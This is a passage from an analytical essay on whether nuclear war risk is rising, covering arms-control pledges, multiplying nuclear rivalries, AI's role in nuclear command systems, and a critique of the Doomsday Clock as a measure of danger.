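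In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) notes that all three countries are already below the old limit of 700 missiles and bombers, and proposes that they pledge to stay there. Countries can count launchers by satellite, so the pledge would not need inspections, but it would not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Declarations without limits are weaker evidence of safety. In January 2022 five nuclear powers, including Russia, affirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought," and Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month.

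Some American officials have more confidence in deterrence. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants limited nuclear options that would give the United States a chance of managing escalation in a conventional war. Such options could deter an enemy from a small nuclear strike, or they could make it easier for a president to order one. Analysts could therefore agree that the United States had acquired these options but disagree about whether the risk had risen.

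### Rivalries and AI in command systems

Before 1964 there was one main pair of nuclear-armed rivals, and now there are six such pairs. Bunn says that systems with several great powers tend to be more prone to war, and asks whether other nuclear states would stay out of a conflict between two of them. By contrast, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons would make more states cautious. In a long-running debate with Waltz, Scott Sagan replied that military organizations make mistakes no rational leader would choose, so each new arsenal adds danger.

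Counting rivalries can't settle this, because some are more dangerous than others. Suppose the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union once carried a risk of 1% a year, and each of today's six carries 0.15%. The number of rivalries would have risen sixfold, but the total risk would have fallen slightly, to 0.9%. More rivalries may also emerge. Bunn guesses that Iran is now more likely to have nuclear weapons in ten years, because the attacks on it have given it more reason to want them.

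Outsiders know least about AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda say AI clearly contributes to many of these systems, and report the common assumption that it mainly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Bunn says all nuclear-armed states are committed to keeping humans in control of launch decisions. Perry World House says governments have found it fairly easy to disavow launches by AI but have made no formal commitment to renounce them. The two may mean different things by a commitment. In either case, a human making the final decision could still rely on an AI system's warning or recommendation.

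Bunn thinks AI could raise the risk by giving leaders bad advice or speeding up battles, or lower it by helping negotiators find ways out of a crisis. The same system could do both. Suppose a convincing false alarm now reaches a leader once in 50 years, and the leader would respond to one in 20 of these alarms by launching. The risk of a mistaken launch is then 0.1% a year. An AI filter might cut such alarms to one in 200 years. But if leaders trusted the filter so much that they would launch in response to one in five of the remaining alarms, the risk would still be 0.1% a year.

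### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known attempt to show whether the danger is growing. Midnight on the Clock stands for global catastrophe, and a board of experts sets the time every year for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. In January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives reasons including three conflicts involving nuclear powers, an arms race, climate change, new biological dangers and the military use of AI.

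A second on the Doomsday Clock does not correspond to any probability, death toll or length of time, so the Clock is not a measurement. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* points out that it combines nuclear war, which could happen within hours, with climate change, whose worst effects could take a century or more. The Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, told the magazine that no equation determines the setting, and declined to explain exactly how the board reaches it. The starting point was also arbitrary. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the first Clock at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 because the position looked good to her.

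The Clock also stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis, which began and ended between two settings. Taken literally, the settings would mean that the world was about five times as far from catastrophe in October 1962 as in January 2026, and no event could show that either setting was wrong.

The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight* mentions critics who object that the Clock relies on subjective judgment. Expert surveys also rely on judgment, but they publish their questions and the spread of the answers, and their respondents give probabilities of defined events. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), the nuclear expert Joseph Cirincione calls the Clock probably the most cited measure of nuclear risk, but wonders what a move from 89 to 75 seconds would mean. Alexandra Bell, who heads the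 Bulletin, describes it as "a call to action," and it may work well as one. The board's written reasons are more useful for estimating the risk than the number of seconds, because readers can check them.

### Is the risk rising?

Observers can sometimes tell whether a risk has risen or fallen without knowing how large it is. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The chance of nuclear war between them was surely higher that week than in an ordinary one, even if the chance in an ordinary week is unknown, because the first steps toward such a war had already happened.

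There is also a reasonable case that the risk has risen over the longer term. Since 2021, Russia has invaded Ukraine, Washington has broken off its strategic talks with Moscow, New START has expired and China has expanded its arsenal. Bunn, Perry World House and the Bulletin all cite developments of this kind, but their agreement is not independent confirmation because they are interpreting the same events. Still, it is hard to name a public change over the same period that would have reduced the risk by as much as these would have raised it.

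The case against is that several changes happen at once, and their net effect depends on how large each danger was originally. Suppose two analysts agree that the total risk used to be 0.6% a year, that the risk of war by false alarm has since halved, and that the risk of a conventional war turning nuclear has risen by half. They could still disagree about whether the total has risen or fallen, because they may disagree about how much of the original 0.6% came from each danger.

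| | False alarm | Escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 0.4% → 0.2% | 0.2% → 0.3% | 0.6% → 0.5% |
| Second analyst | 0.2% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.6% | 0.6% → 0.7% |

The first concludes that the risk has fallen and the second that it has risen, although they agree about every change. To settle the question, they would need the kind of estimate that nobody has been able to establish.

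Secrecy also biases the visible evidence, and the bias could run in either direction. If states make threats in public but show restraint in private, as Nelson and Montgomery point out, outsiders may overestimate the danger. But outsiders may also not hear about a new close call, which would lead them to underestimate it.

The answer also depends on which year today is compared with. Nuclear risk has probably risen since 2021, because most of the known changes since then point that way, but nobody can say by how much. A comparison with 1962 or 1983 is much harder. There are far fewer warheads than in 1983, but more nuclear rivals, and China is much stronger. The evidence is too weak to support the Clock's present setting, which implies that the world is closer to catastrophe than ever before.
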